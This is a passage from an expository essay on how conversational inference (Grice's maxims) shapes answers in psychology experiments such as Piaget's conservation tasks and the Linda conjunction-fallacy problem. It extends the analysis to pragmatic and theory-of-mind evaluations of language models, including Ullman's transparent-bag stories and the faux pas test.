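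In 1974, Susan Rose and Marion Blank found that six-year-olds did better when asked only the question after the change than when asked Piaget's two questions, one before it and one after. Ten years later, Judith Samuel and Peter Bryant ran a larger study, summarised in ShortCutsTV's teaching handout *Samuel & Bryant (1984)* (2017). They tested 252 children aged five and a half to eight on number, mass and volume, using counters, modelling clay and glasses of liquid. One group answered both questions. Another saw the change and answered only the final question. A third saw only the final arrangement.

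Children made the most errors when asked two questions and generally the fewest when asked one. The group that never saw the change came in between, so the children in the one-question group were probably using what they had seen earlier and not just judging by appearances. But older children did better than younger ones in every condition, which the number of questions cannot explain.

In 1987, Costas Porpodas accepted that extra questions cause trouble but gave a different reason. He thought the talking made it harder for children to carry over information from before the change. If so, the problem is memory and has little to do with what the child thinks the adult wants.

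Baucal, Arcidiacono and Budjevac (2012), in *Is there an equal (amount of) juice?*, describe the evidence from later studies as mixed, since asking the question only once made the task easier in some studies but not in others. They tried to isolate the effect of repetition in 104 first-graders from a suburb of Belgrade, whose average age was seven years and eight months. Each child did the standard task, with a taller, thinner glass, and another in which the experimenter poured the juice into a glass of the same shape. The juice looked the same in the new glass, so a child who changed their answer was presumably responding to the situation rather than to how the juice looked.

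Of the 104 children, 58 changed their answer when the adult repeated the question. The order of the tasks mattered here too, with 34 of 50 changing their answer when this task came first and 24 of 54 when it came second. If the repeated question alone explained failure on the standard task, all 58 should have failed that task as well, but 11 passed. Baucal and colleagues suggest that repeating a question is more puzzling when nothing has visibly happened. In the standard task, the new glass gives the adult a reason to ask again.

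Twenty-two of the children then solved the tasks in pairs, and one girl, Milica, changed her mind. While the experimenter was setting up two equal glasses, she said, "Now it's the same." The experimenter, speaking over her, repeated the standard question. Her partner Ivan agreed that the glasses looked equal, but Milica now said "no no no", pointed to a difference of one line in the level, and persuaded him. The repeated question seems to have prompted her to look for a difference, and she may have found a real one, because people rarely pour two glasses to exactly the same height.

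The conservation studies make it hard to treat a wrong answer in Piaget's task as proof that a child lacks the concept, but they don't show that most four-year-olds have it. The share of children who succeed ranges from 5% to more than 90%, depending on the version of the task and the children's age, and each version contains its own hints about the expected answer.

### Where the maxims stop applying

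Grice's maxims describe people who are trying to exchange information efficiently. Lee points out that the maxims don't fit all talk, even within one society. People who swap anecdotes for fun enjoy exaggeration and digression, and don't mind if a good story is longer than necessary.

Norms also differ between societies. Lee cites the anthropologist Michelle Rosaldo, who reported that the Ilongot of the Philippines cared more about whether a remark maintained social roles and relationships than about whether it was true. In 1976, Elinor Ochs Keenan questioned whether Grice's maxims are universal, having found that villagers in Madagascar often held back information that a listener wanted. In such a community, someone who gives a vague answer may know more than they say.

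This work concerns everyday talk, not tests, but it is relevant to Luria's interviews. The villager who refused to talk about the bears was following something very like Grice's rule against saying things without adequate evidence, but the tester wanted him to suspend it.

Lee notes that psychologists in this field have gathered much evidence that their subjects follow something like Grice's maxims, but have not explored different norms. She concludes that researchers should treat the maxims as working hypotheses and check them for each kind of experiment.

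Expecting relevance can also make subjects wary. Eleanor Singer, Hans-Jürgen Hippler and Schwarz found that the more emphatically they promised confidentiality in a survey, the fewer people were willing to take part. In their view, people assumed the promise was relevant to the questions ahead, and so expected embarrassing or incriminating ones.

Other subjects may stop assuming that the experimenter is cooperating. People familiar with psychological testing know that the stated purpose of an experiment is often not the real one. Lee thinks it would be reasonable for them to stop expecting the experimenter to be truthful, informative or relevant, and to try to uncover the real purpose or frustrate it. Psychology students are the most likely to think this way, and much of this research uses them as subjects. Schwarz and colleagues asked the 44 people in their Heidelberg experiment afterwards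 whether they had been suspicious, and none had doubted the story about the computer.

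## The Linda problem and the dispute over misunderstanding and error

In the problem about Jack, the best estimate depends on how common his hobbies are among engineers, and people can reasonably disagree about that. In another problem from the same two psychologists, most people give an answer that breaks a rule of probability whatever they believe about the person described. Psychologists have argued since the 1980s about whether these people reason badly or answer a different question from the one the experimenter meant to ask.

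Under the conjunction rule, A and B cannot both be true more often than A is true, or P(A and B) ≤ P(A). Suppose 1,000 women fit some description, 20 of them are bank tellers, and 18 of those 20 are also active feminists. A woman picked at random from the 1,000 has a 2% chance of being a bank teller and a 1.8% chance of being both. If all 20 tellers were active feminists, the two chances would be equal, but the second could never be larger, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

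Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Subjects ranked eight statements about her from most to least probable, including one that she works as a bank teller and one that she is both a bank teller and an active feminist. Anyone who ranks the second above the first breaks the conjunction rule, and Tversky and Kahneman called this the conjunction fallacy.

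Among undergraduates with no training in statistics, 89% committed the conjunction fallacy, as did 90% of graduate and medical students who had taken at least one statistics course and 85% of doctoral students in decision science who had taken several advanced ones. Tversky and Kahneman had expected even untrained subjects to notice that one statement included the other. They then gave 142 undergraduates only the two critical statements, and 85% chose the conjunction.

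Tversky and Kahneman argued that people judge probability by how well Linda matches a stereotype. A separate group ranked the statements by how much she resembled a typical member of each class, and their average ranks correlated at 0.98 with the average ranks for probability. When subjects learned only that Linda was a 31-year-old woman, almost all of them obeyed the conjunction rule. The description therefore produces the wrong answer, but this could be because it resembles a stereotype or because it changes what subjects think the question is.

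### The conversational reading of Linda

Lee points out that subjects don't need the description of Linda to compare the two critical statements, although it helps them rank the other six. A subject who expects the experimenter to provide relevant information will therefore look for a reading of the problem in which Linda's character matters.

One such reading takes "probable" to mean plausible or reasonable in light of the evidence, as it can in ordinary English. Nothing about Linda suggests that she works in a bank, but her student politics make it plausible that she is a feminist bank teller. Someone who reads the word this way can rank the conjunction higher without making a mistake about probability.

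A subject may also take "Linda is a bank teller" to imply that she is not a feminist, just as a waiter who offers a choice between coffee and coffee with milk means black coffee by the first. Of the 1,000 women above, only two are bank tellers who are not feminists and 18 are feminist bank tellers, so a subject who reads the statement this way is right to rank the conjunction higher.

Tversky and Kahneman had considered Grice's work themselves. They agreed that "feminist bank teller" might be the better reply to someone who asks what Linda is up to these days, because it is much more informative and only a little less likely to be true. But they doubted that subjects would take a request to rank statements by probability as a request for informative replies.

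### Tversky and Kahneman's own controls

They also changed the problem in several ways that should make a misreading less likely.

| Change to the problem | Misreading it should reduce | Subjects who still favoured the conjunction |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects rate each statement from 1 to 9 | "Bank teller" as "not a feminist" | 82% of 119 |
| "Bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | "Bank teller" as "not a feminist" | 57% of 75 |
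| Subjects say which statement they would bet on to win $10 | "Probable" as "plausible" | 56% of 60 |

The last two changes removed much of the effect, which suggests that misreadings had inflated the original figures. More than half of the subjects still favoured the conjunction.

Tversky and Kahneman checked the interpretation directly in a study of 103 physicians. In one case, a woman had a blood clot in the lung, which often causes shortness of breath but very rarely causes partial paralysis. The physicians ranked possible symptoms by probability, with a reminder that the patient could have more than one. Across five such cases, an average of 91% ranked the likely and unlikely symptoms together above the unlikely symptom alone. They were then asked whether they had taken a listed symptom to be the patient's only one or one of those she had. Of the 62 who answered, 60 chose the second,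 so few of them can have read "partial paralysis" as "partial paralysis without shortness of breath".

Another test used neither the word "probable" nor the word "and". Students chose a sequence of colours and won $25 if it came up during 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red-green-red-red-red, and another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start. The longer sequence cannot appear unless the shorter one does, yet 65% of the 125 students who played for real money chose the longer one.

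Even here the task may have been unclear. The psychologist Ranald Macdonald suggested that students thought they were betting on how many reds and greens came up, in any order. In that case the longer option would be about twice as likely to win (8.2% against 4.1%).

### What subjects took the words to mean

Of these controls, only the one with physicians involved asking subjects how they had understood the statements. Dulany and Hilton (1991) also asked subjects this in *Conversational Implicature, Conscious Representation, and the Conjunction Fallacy*. According to Lee, they found that only 28% understood "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" as Tversky and Kahneman had intended. Tversky and Kahneman had already seen signs that subjects misunderstood the phrase. When different groups rated one version each, the average was 3.3 for "bank teller" and 3.9 for the version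 with "whether or not", although the two are logically equivalent. They thought subjects might have taken the phrase as a hint that Linda leaned slightly towards feminism.

In another of Dulany and Hilton's experiments, 61 people who had already done the Linda problem chose among four readings of "bank teller": that she was not active in the movement, that she probably was, that she probably was not, or that she might or might not be. Of the 32 people who had favoured the conjunction, 16 (26% of all 61) chose the last reading, the only one on which Dulany and Hilton counted the answer as a fallacy. Across all their experiments, they put the rate of genuine fallacies between 0% and 38%.

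Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, examined how people understand the word "probability". They gave the Linda problem to 18 students in Munich, 15 of whom broke the conjunction rule. The students then explained the task to an imaginary person who did not know the German word for probability. Only 7 of their 39 paraphrases were mathematical. Next, they read a list of 13 meanings and ticked those that matched their own understanding. Only 8 of their 64 choices, or about 12%, were mathematical. They most often chose possibility, conceivability, plausibility and reasonableness.

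The list contained only three mathematical meanings, so random ticking would have produced about 23%. The students did avoid mathematical meanings, but less strongly than the 12% suggests. In both this study and Dulany and Hilton's, subjects described their reading after answering, so some may have chosen a reading that made their answer look sensible.

A better test changes how participants interpret the question, then checks whether their answers change. Hertwig and Gigerenzer asked 22 students how good an example Linda was of a feminist, a bank teller and a feminist bank teller, and only then asked which statement was most probable. The first question gave the students a use for Linda's description. It also implied that "probable" meant something other than "a good example", since a cooperative speaker does not ask the same thing twice. Of these students, 59% violated the conjunction rule,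 compared with 88% of those who got only the probability question. When other students did the tasks while thinking aloud, the rate was 27% with the earlier question and 82% without it. Hertwig and Gigerenzer could not explain why thinking aloud made the earlier question so much more effective.

### Counting women instead of judging Linda

The largest improvement came from replacing probabilities with numbers of people. In this version, 200 women in an opinion poll share Linda's features, and subjects estimate how many are bank tellers, how many are active feminists and how many are both. None of 20 students in one of Hertwig and Gigerenzer's studies broke the rule, and 3 of 23 (13%) did in another.

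Tversky and Kahneman had already found that such wording helps, but they thought it helped people reason. In their view, a subject who pictures a group of women can see that the feminist bank tellers are part of the bank tellers. The new wording therefore supplies the hardest step, which is the insight the problem is supposed to test.

Hertwig and Gigerenzer tried to separate the two explanations. In one version, they kept the 200 women but said that Linda had been picked from them by chance, and asked for the "probability" that she was a bank teller. Violations rose to 67%. In another, they described a single Linda and asked subjects to imagine women like her, without giving the size of the group. They still asked a "how many" question, and only 16% violated the rule. So the form of the question mattered more than the mention of a group.

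People also break the conjunction rule less often when they estimate numbers than when they rank statements. Violation rates in the usual ranking version and the frequency version differed by roughly 70 percentage points, and Hertwig and Gigerenzer attributed about 30 of those points to the response format.

The results of Tversky and Kahneman's survey problem are harder to explain by the ambiguity of "probability". They asked 147 students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one. Hertwig and Gigerenzer themselves classify "percentage" as a mathematical term, but 65% of the students gave a higher figure for the second question. These students do not seem to have misread it as asking what percentage of men over 55 had had a heart attack, because others who were asked exactly that gave an average of 59%, well above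 the 45% that these students gave.

The rate fell to 25% when the question was how many of 100 men were in each group, and to 11% when subjects also estimated the number of men over 55. The question was already clear, so these changes probably helped subjects reason about it rather than understand it.

### Later tests with bets and an extra option

Critics of the conversational reading have since designed tests that block particular misreadings while giving less help with the reasoning. Tentori, Bonini and Osherson (2004), in *The conjunction fallacy*, offered three options instead of two. For Linda, these would be "bank teller", "bank teller and feminist" and "bank teller and not a feminist". When the third option is listed, a cooperative reader has no reason to take "bank teller" to mean "bank teller and not a feminist". The researchers also checked whether subjects accepted that an "and"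 statement is true only if both its parts are.

Katya Tentori reviewed these and other results in a later chapter, *What Can the Conjunction Fallacy Tell Us About Human Reasoning?* She reports that the third option lowered the rate of violations but that the fallacy remained prevalent.

Asking subjects to bet avoids the ambiguity of the word "probable", because someone who wants to win money should choose the event more likely to happen, whatever they think the word means. Sides, Osherson and colleagues (2002), in *On the reality of the conjunction fallacy*, combined bets with statements that were unambiguously conjunctions. Their subjects committed the fallacy as often when betting as under the usual instructions about probability. Bonini, Tentori and Osherson (2004), in *A Different Conjunction Fallacy*, discouraged subjects from reading "p" as "p and not q" and also told them that a bet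 on a conjunction paid only if both events happened. Subjects still frequently violated the conjunction rule.

That left the word "and", which does not always describe an overlap. Someone who invites friends and colleagues to a party is not inviting only the colleagues who are also friends. Ralph Hertwig and two coauthors argued in 2008 that such meanings could account for the supposed fallacy. Tentori and Crupi (2012) used the Hertwig team's procedure to check how subjects understood the word, and their two experiments contradicted the team's results.

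Tentori concludes that the original error rates were somewhat inflated, but that a carefully worded problem can still produce the error in more than half of judgements. That figure applies to suitable scenarios chosen by the researchers. Tversky and Kahneman also said they had built their problems to elicit errors, so the results don't show how often people make such errors in general. The betting studies still make it hard to believe that misunderstanding explains all the errors, or that the true rate in the Linda problem is close to zero.

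### Whether charity can excuse any answer

Philosophers use "charity" to mean interpreting what people say and believe in a way that makes it reasonable. Lee's "Gricean charity" adds conversational norms to the usual standards of logic and probability. Before calling a subject irrational, a researcher should consider what a cooperative listener would have taken the question to mean.

The Linda studies show why critics worry that such charity can excuse any answer. Subjects who fail when asked what is "probable" may have taken the word to mean "plausible", and those who fail when asked to bet may have misunderstood the bet, as Macdonald proposed for the die. Tversky and Kahneman also asked for "interpretive charity" but warned against after-the-fact explanations that the subjects themselves would not accept.

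Lee demands evidence of how subjects understood the task, which researchers can get by asking them to paraphrase the question, choose among possible meanings or explain their answers. She acknowledges that these reports are imperfect because people often lack insight into their own inferences. Researchers can avoid relying on self-reports alone by changing the context, as Hertwig and Gigerenzer did with their question about typical examples. Most of their subjects who did not think aloud still broke the rule afterwards, and Lee thinks this shows more accurately how they judge probability.

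Keith Stanovich and Richard West raised a related suspicion, that researchers who defend human rationality closely examine studies in which people do badly but rarely those in which people do well. Lee replies that the same standard of evidence should apply to both. Hertwig and Gigerenzer's recordings show why it should. Among the students who thought aloud after the question about typical examples, 16 ranked the conjunction last, as the rule allows. Only five of them mentioned that feminist bank tellers are a subset of bank tellers. Seven thought that nobody could be both a feminist and a bank teller. A scorer would mark those seven correct, although they had relied on a stereotype.

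### What a wrong answer can mean

Tversky and Kahneman proposed a way to tell an error from a misunderstanding. After a suitable explanation, people who committed a fallacy should agree that they made a real mistake, not just a verbal one, and that they should have known better, while people who misunderstood should insist that they knew the right answer all along. When the researchers confronted 24 physicians with their answers, most seemed surprised and dismayed, and none defended the answers. But one subject in the Linda studies accepted the rule and then said, "I thought you only asked for my opinion." Such discussions are also weak evidence in one respect, because Orne's work suggests that subjects tend to go along with an experimenter.

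Tentori thinks that people confuse how probable a statement is with how strongly the evidence supports it. In one experiment, her team asked subjects which of three statements was most probable: that M. is Swiss, that M. is Swiss and can ski, or that M. is Swiss and has a driving licence. Subjects thought a Swiss person was more likely to have a licence than to be able to ski, but that being Swiss was stronger evidence of being able to ski. Of those who wrongly chose a conjunction, 79% chose the one about skiing.

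This result could come from a reasoning error in which people judge how strongly the evidence supports a statement instead of how probable it is. It could also come from people reading "probable" as "plausible", since a plausible statement has something in its favour. The wrong answers alone cannot show which explanation is right, but someone who makes the same choice in a bet, knowing that both events must happen to win, has probably made an error.

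A subject who takes "bank teller" to mean a teller who is not a feminist, and then picks the feminist teller, has correctly answered a different question. Others misunderstand the question and also reason badly about it. Lee describes subjects in Dulany and Hilton's study who said that being a bank teller was common to both statements and was therefore "a constant that cancelled". They then judged only whether Linda was a feminist. Cancelling the shared part does not make the conjunction more probable. If 18 of 20 bank tellers are feminists, it leaves 90% for "feminist bank teller" and 100% for "bank teller".

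Lee argues that subjects who take "probable" to mean "plausible" have changed the question and still reasoned badly, because the part the two options share does not cancel under that reading either. Cancelling it would be sound only for someone who also took "bank teller" to mean "a bank teller who is not a feminist", since the remaining choice would then be between a feminist and a non-feminist. To know whether a subject who cancelled made a mistake, a researcher therefore also has to ask what that subject thought "bank teller" meant.

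## What language models take from wording meant for people

A test written for people relies on its readers to supply what the words leave out. When a language model gives an answer that the scoring key rejects, conversational inference could be involved in three ways:

- The model makes no such inference. It takes the words literally or falls back on a familiar pattern.
- The model makes an inference, but a different one from most people's.
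- The model makes the same inference as many people, and the key counts it as an error.

Suppose a guest says, "It's cold in here." A host who replies "Yes, 15 degrees" has taken the words literally, and one who apologises for the colour of the curtains has inferred something odd. A host who shuts the window has understood the guest, but would be marked wrong if the test's answer key accepted only a remark about temperature.

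### Instructions that don't match the task

In an early study of deliberately bad instructions, published in 2022, Albert Webson and Ellie Pavlick tested whether models could tell if one sentence followed from another. Some prompts asked this clearly, some contained an irrelevant sentence instead of a question, and some asked for a different task. GPT-3 and two other models did about equally well with all three kinds of prompt. Webson and Pavlick therefore doubted that models used instructions as people do, but they had not tested their assumption that people would do badly without a proper instruction.

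In *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) gave people recruited online one yes-or-no test item each, without practice or feedback. One item had a passage about the La Scala opera house, then the remark "Single-family zoning is bad", then a claim that La Scala is in Milan, with a question mark. Such items gave no instructions, but people usually ignored the stray remark and judged whether the passage supported the claim. When the remark was a sentence about Middle English, people were right 79% of the time and four models between 67% and 83%.

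People and most of the models responded differently to misleading instructions. One item explained what male and female rabbits are called, then asked whether the passage shared many words with the sentence "A Female rabbit is called a buck". The correct answer is yes, even though the passage contradicts the sentence. The researchers built every misleading item this way, so that a subject's answer showed which task the subject had done. People mostly followed the instructions, but T0++ and Flan-T5, and to a lesser extent GPT-3.5, tended to judge whether the sentence followed from the passage, whatever the instructions were.

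People's behaviour in both conditions fits the idea that they were looking for the tester's purpose. Because a remark about zoning cannot be a request, they looked for one in the rest of the item, whereas they treated the question about shared words as a request and answered it. The older models gave the same answers as people when the instruction was useless, but apparently not by looking for a purpose, because they often answered the same way even when the instruction was clear.

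The June 2023 version of GPT-4 behaved more like people, but erratically. When the prompt asked whether two sentences had the same meaning, people answered that question every time, while GPT-4 always judged whether one sentence followed from the other. Webson and colleagues acknowledged that checking a claim against a passage may be an unusually natural default. Flan-T5 had been trained on that task, although T0++ had not.

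### Hints, refusals and jokes

Hu, Floyd and colleagues (2023) tested implied meaning directly in *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models*, using multiple-choice items in which each wrong answer represents a particular kind of mistake. In one item, a woman sees her husband getting ready to leave, gestures towards an overflowing garbage bag and asks, "Are you going out?" One wrong answer is the literal reading, that she wants to know his plans. Another, that she wants him to bring friends over, has only a loose connection to going out.

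The two best models, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and Google's Flan-T5, came close to the human average on some of the seven tasks. They did worst on jokes, irony and replies that openly break one of Grice's maxims, such as praising the coffee to avoid a question. When the models were wrong, they mostly chose the literal option, as people did. However, they did reasonably well on most tasks even when the researchers shuffled the words of the story, so they may have relied partly on which words appeared rather than on what the story said. The researchers did not give the shuffled stories to people.

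*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo et al., 2024) reported that GPT-4 did better than a sample of about 50 people at explaining hints and recognising irony, but worse on faux pas. GPT-3.5 matched people on hints and did worse on irony. It was therefore already wrong in 2023, when these tests took place, to say that language models in general miss implied meaning. But the test items were short English stories, each written to test one thing.

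Two 2026 studies used harder material. For *VakyArth* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), native speakers wrote 578 items in Hindi, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. In one item, a Hindi speaker answers an invitation with the equivalent of "Let's see, I'll try". Native speakers recognise a polite refusal, but models predicted that she would come. In another, a Tamil mother tells departing guests to wet their hands and go, a conventional invitation to stay for a meal. Three of the five models interpreted this as telling the guests to eat at home, and two interpreted it as advice on hygiene.

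When a multiple-choice item had a clearly literal wrong option, the models chose it in 59.1% of their errors, compared with the 33.3% expected from picking at random among the three wrong options. The models' errors therefore favored the literal option, but this does not show that people's errors would follow a different pattern. Wrong options are rarely equally tempting, and people also tend to pick the literal one when they are wrong.

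Some of these items also require knowledge that conversational inference cannot supply. A visitor who has never heard the Tamil expression could follow all of Grice's reasoning without guessing that it means "stay and eat". Singh and colleagues tested five open-weight models but no leading closed ones. The best, Gemma-4-31B, chose the right option 86% of the time. The main test used Latin letters, as Indian users often do when typing. In a separate comparison, accuracy rose from 70.6% to 76.5% when the items were in each language's own script.

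Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026), in *PILAPS*, tested eight models on 1,886 items in English and Mandarin Chinese. The hardest items came from two television comedies, *The Big Bang Theory* and *My Own Swordsman*, and ten native speakers of each language answered them too. The percentages of correct answers on these items were:

| Task | Native speakers | Gemini-3.5-Flash | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Average of eight models |
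|---|---|---|---|---|
| English jokes | 66% | 78% | 62% | 42% |
| English irony | 85% | 95% | 85% | 54% |
| English broken maxims | 79% | 87% | 65% | 53% |
| Chinese jokes | 67% | 85% | 78% | 42% |
| Chinese irony | 90% | 95% | 78% | 52% |
| Chinese broken maxims | 91% | 90% | 88% | 49% |

On average, the eight models scored far below native speakers on every task, but Gemini-3.5-Flash beat the native speakers on five of the six. The average includes several small models, one of which found the right ending for only 18% of the English jokes. A general statement about "language models" based on that average would be wrong about the best model. The human figures are also rough, because each comes from only ten people.

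In all six comparisons, literal answers made up a larger share of the models' errors than of people's. The gap was widest for Chinese irony, at 76% for the models and 15% for native speakers. But native speakers made only about 20 errors on that task, so the 15% amounts to three answers. The 76% pools the errors of all eight models, and the weaker models made most of them, so we can't infer much from it about Gemini's errors.

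Cao and colleagues also tried telling models to think about the speaker's state of mind before answering. This reduced the share of literal errors, but on the short purpose-written items the remaining errors shifted towards wrong non-literal readings and irrelevant answers. A model prompted to look beyond the literal words may therefore still miss the meaning a person would find. The researchers switched off or minimised the models' built-in reasoning throughout the study, so the same models might do better or worse in ordinary use.

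### What "if" implies

Conditional sentences allow a closer comparison, because people in conversation often infer more from them than logic supports. Someone who says "If you mow the lawn, I'll give you $50" usually implies that there will be no money otherwise. Someone who says "If you're hungry, there's pizza in the oven" means that there is pizza either way. Linguists call the second kind a biscuit conditional. In classical logic, both sentences rule out only the case where the "if" part is true and the other part is false, so nothing follows about the money if you don't mow the lawn, or about the pizza if you aren't hungry.

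In *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*, Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026) compared 313 people with 25 models in Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish. The models, tested in October and November 2025, included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one item, the lawn has not been mowed, and Mary had said that Paul would get €50 if he mowed it. The question is whether, based on what Mary says, Paul got the money, and the expected answer is "no". In another, John is not hungry, and Mary says that if he is hungry, there is pizza in the oven. The question is whether there is pizza in the oven, and the expected answer is "yes".

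People gave the expected answer to more than 88% of the lawn items and 57% of the pizza items. Most of the models applied one rule to every item. Twelve, including the three named above, followed classical logic. Another eight, including Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o-mini, treated every "if" as "only if". Llama 3.3 therefore gave the expected answer to 97% of the lawn items but only 17% of the pizza items. Its high score on the lawn items is weak evidence of sensitivity to context, since the same rule produced its low score on the pizza items. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the expected answer to 11% of the lawn items and 3% of the pizza items.

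Morosi and colleagues conclude that models tend to interpret wording literally and neglect context. That may be right, but the first group's answers are logically correct. We can't tell from what Mary said whether Paul got €50, since he might have earned it by washing the car, so answering "no" would be a well-known fallacy in formal logic.

The question also begins "Based on what Mary says", which sounds like the start of a logic exercise. The young Uzbek who overheard Luria's bear problem began the answer with "From your words" and gave the answer the tester wanted. A model that sticks to Mary's words may have made no inference about the conversation, or it may have inferred that the tester wants strict logic. The experiment cannot distinguish between these possibilities. It would help if the question came from someone with an everyday motive, such as a friend who wonders whether Paul can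 pay for dinner.

On the pizza items, people's answers differed from the answer key 43% of the time, so a model that disagrees with the key may still be behaving like a person. Checking this would require comparing the model's answers with all the answers people gave, including those that don't match the key.

### When an acted scene becomes a text

A model may infer too much from the wording. In the false-belief test, a classic test of theory of mind, a child watches dolls act out a story in which Sally leaves the room and Anne moves Sally's sandwich. The child then says where Sally will look for it. To pass, the child has to realise that Sally still believes the sandwich is in its old place. The child sees the whole scene and can choose what to attend to, but to give the test to a language model, someone has to write the scene down and decide which facts to mention.

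Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, argue that turning a scene into a description changes the test. People expect speakers to say only what is worth saying, so in a description "everything becomes somewhat relevant". A child watching the dolls can treat a detail as background more easily than a reader of the story can, because someone chose to mention that detail in the story.

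The researchers' first example is a story about a transparent bag of popcorn with a misleading label. They add that the character cannot smell or taste what is in the bag. A child watching an actor with a bag would not think about this, but a reader may wonder why the writer mentions it and conclude that the character will have to rely on the label. The researchers admit that the example is a little contrived.

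A second example comes from a published set of test items. A hard drive contains audio files, "yet, confusingly", its label says video. A newly hired engineer finds the drive, and her boss tells her that it holds audio and that she should ignore the label. She then reads the label. According to the answer key, she believes her boss. But the word "confusingly" suggests that somebody will be confused, so a reader may expect the engineer to believe the label.

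People also pick up on such hints, but Hu, Sosa and Ullman suggest that people may be better than models at ignoring them when they know they are being tested. Instruction tuning rewards models for being cooperative, which might lead them to read meaning into irrelevant details. On this account, a model answers wrongly because it treats the writer as a cooperative speaker, much as children may have done with the adult who lengthened a row of counters. The researchers did not test this possible explanation experimentally.

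People seldom write down what is obvious, so text under-represents many ordinary events. Few writers, for example, explain that a person looking at a clear plastic bag can tell what is inside. A model may therefore assign a low probability to a description of something normal.

### The transparent bag

The bag of popcorn comes from a dispute over whether language models have theory of mind. In Michal Kosinski's version, Sam finds a bag full of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and reads the label but cannot see inside. GPT-3.5 had to complete a sentence about what Sam believes is in the bag. It gave a 99% probability to "chocolate", which is the correct answer because Sam has only the label to go by.

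Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, changed the story so that Sam should no longer be fooled. He expected anyone with theory of mind to cope easily with the changes. GPT-3.5 continued to predict that Sam would believe the label:

| Change to the story | Probability of "chocolate" |
|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% |
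| A friend whom Sam believes has told her that the bag holds popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |

The result for the transparent bag depended on small details of the prompt. Ullman also tried a second ending, in which Sam is delighted to have found the bag and the model fills in what she loves eating, as a test of what she believes is inside. GPT-3.5 gave "popcorn" a probability of 58% and "chocolate" 36%. Ullman had first reported that "chocolate" was likelier, and traced the mistake to an extra space before one sentence of the prompt. Neither what Sam believes nor what the writer implies can explain this effect.

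### Why a model might say "chocolate"

One explanation is that the model had learned the usual pattern of such stories, in which the character is always fooled. Ullman's alterations to another false-belief story support this. John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, then Mark moves it to a box and leaves too. When both return, Mark should think the cat is in the box, because he put it there. GPT-3.5 gave "basket" a probability of 99%. In the story, neither man knows what happened while he was away, so a careful reader might wonder whether the cat has moved again, but that doubt wouldn't justify near certainty that Mark expects it in the basket.

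Another explanation is that the model lacks one ordinary step between seeing and believing. Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, tested this by spelling out one step at a time. They used 14 stories about transparent containers with wrong labels and ran each version 20 times. In one, Anna finds a container of ice cream labelled "jam" and is delighted, and the model has to choose which of the two she loves eating. Guessing would give 50%. GPT-4's results, again from a June 2023 version, were:

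| What the story says | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The container is transparent, and she reads the label | 20% |
| The same, adding that anyone can see inside | 20% |
| She reads the label, then looks at the container | 40% |
| She also recognises what is inside | 90% |
| She also recognises what the label says | 27% |
| She also visualises what is inside | 56% |

GPT-4's 20% accuracy was much worse than guessing, so the label was biasing it towards the wrong answer. Stating that anyone can see inside the bag made no difference, so not knowing what "transparent" means does not seem to be the main obstacle. This weakens a suggestion in *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) that models struggle because they learn only from language and have never seen a transparent bag. Accuracy reached 90% only when the story said that the character recognised the contents. Nearly identical sentences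 about the label or visualising helped much less.

Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 fails to infer that someone who looks at a transparent container will recognise its contents. But the result is also consistent with GPT-4 inferring too much. Ullman himself remarks that reading the label is redundant when Sam can see the popcorn. A reader who expects every sentence to be relevant may decide that the label must matter after all, perhaps because Sam has not looked properly. Adding a sentence that says she recognises the contents would help in either case, by correcting that misreading or by supplying the missing inference. GPT-3.5 reached only 54% with that sentence added, so it probably had other difficulties too.

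Later models have given different answers to Ullman's prompt. According to an informal forum post, *A T-o-M test*, Claude 3 Opus correctly answered "popcorn", while GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 answered "chocolate". Ullman's wording had been public for a year when Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in 2024, so a right answer could come from better inference or from training on the item itself. Hu, Sosa and Ullman call the latter "training away" a test, and they advise using models that stay fixed and that anyone can inspect.

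The remaining explanation is that people say "chocolate" too. Ullman had assumed that they would not, but Strachan and colleagues tested this by giving versions of his altered stories to 757 people, one each. People failed on half of the alterations, although both people and models had been almost perfect on ordinary false-belief stories. The researchers could not tell whether people and models had stuck to the familiar script or had not thought through what transparency implies. People may also have taken the mention of the label as a hint.

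The models still did significantly worse than people on the altered stories, as Hu, Sosa and Ullman note, so a reading shared with people cannot explain all of the models' errors. But the human results weaken one of Ullman's arguments. He held that a few telling failures should outweigh many successes, because a machine that gets 5 × 5 right but fails completely at 213 × 261 has not learned to multiply. If failing an altered story showed that a model lacked theory of mind, it would show the same about many of the 757 people.

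## When the response format and scoring key misjudge a model

A model can understand a test item as most people do and still lose the point because the scoring key doesn't credit its answer. This can happen when the key depends on a standard of evidence that the question doesn't state. For example, "Did she know?" doesn't specify how sure the subject should be before answering "no". A witness in court should say "I can't be certain" unless something settles the matter, whereas a friend discussing the same event would give the most likely explanation. If the key lists only "no", the subject has to guess that the friend's standard applies.

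### What Lisa knew about the curtains

In 2023, Strachan and colleagues gave people and models a set of theory-of-mind tests, including the faux pas test. A faux pas is a remark that hurts someone because the speaker doesn't know, or has forgotten, something important. In one story, Jill has just moved house and put up new curtains. Her friend Lisa visits, calls the curtains horrible and says she hopes Jill will replace them. Subjects are asked whether anyone said something they shouldn't have, and what it was. The scored question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the only correct answer is "no".

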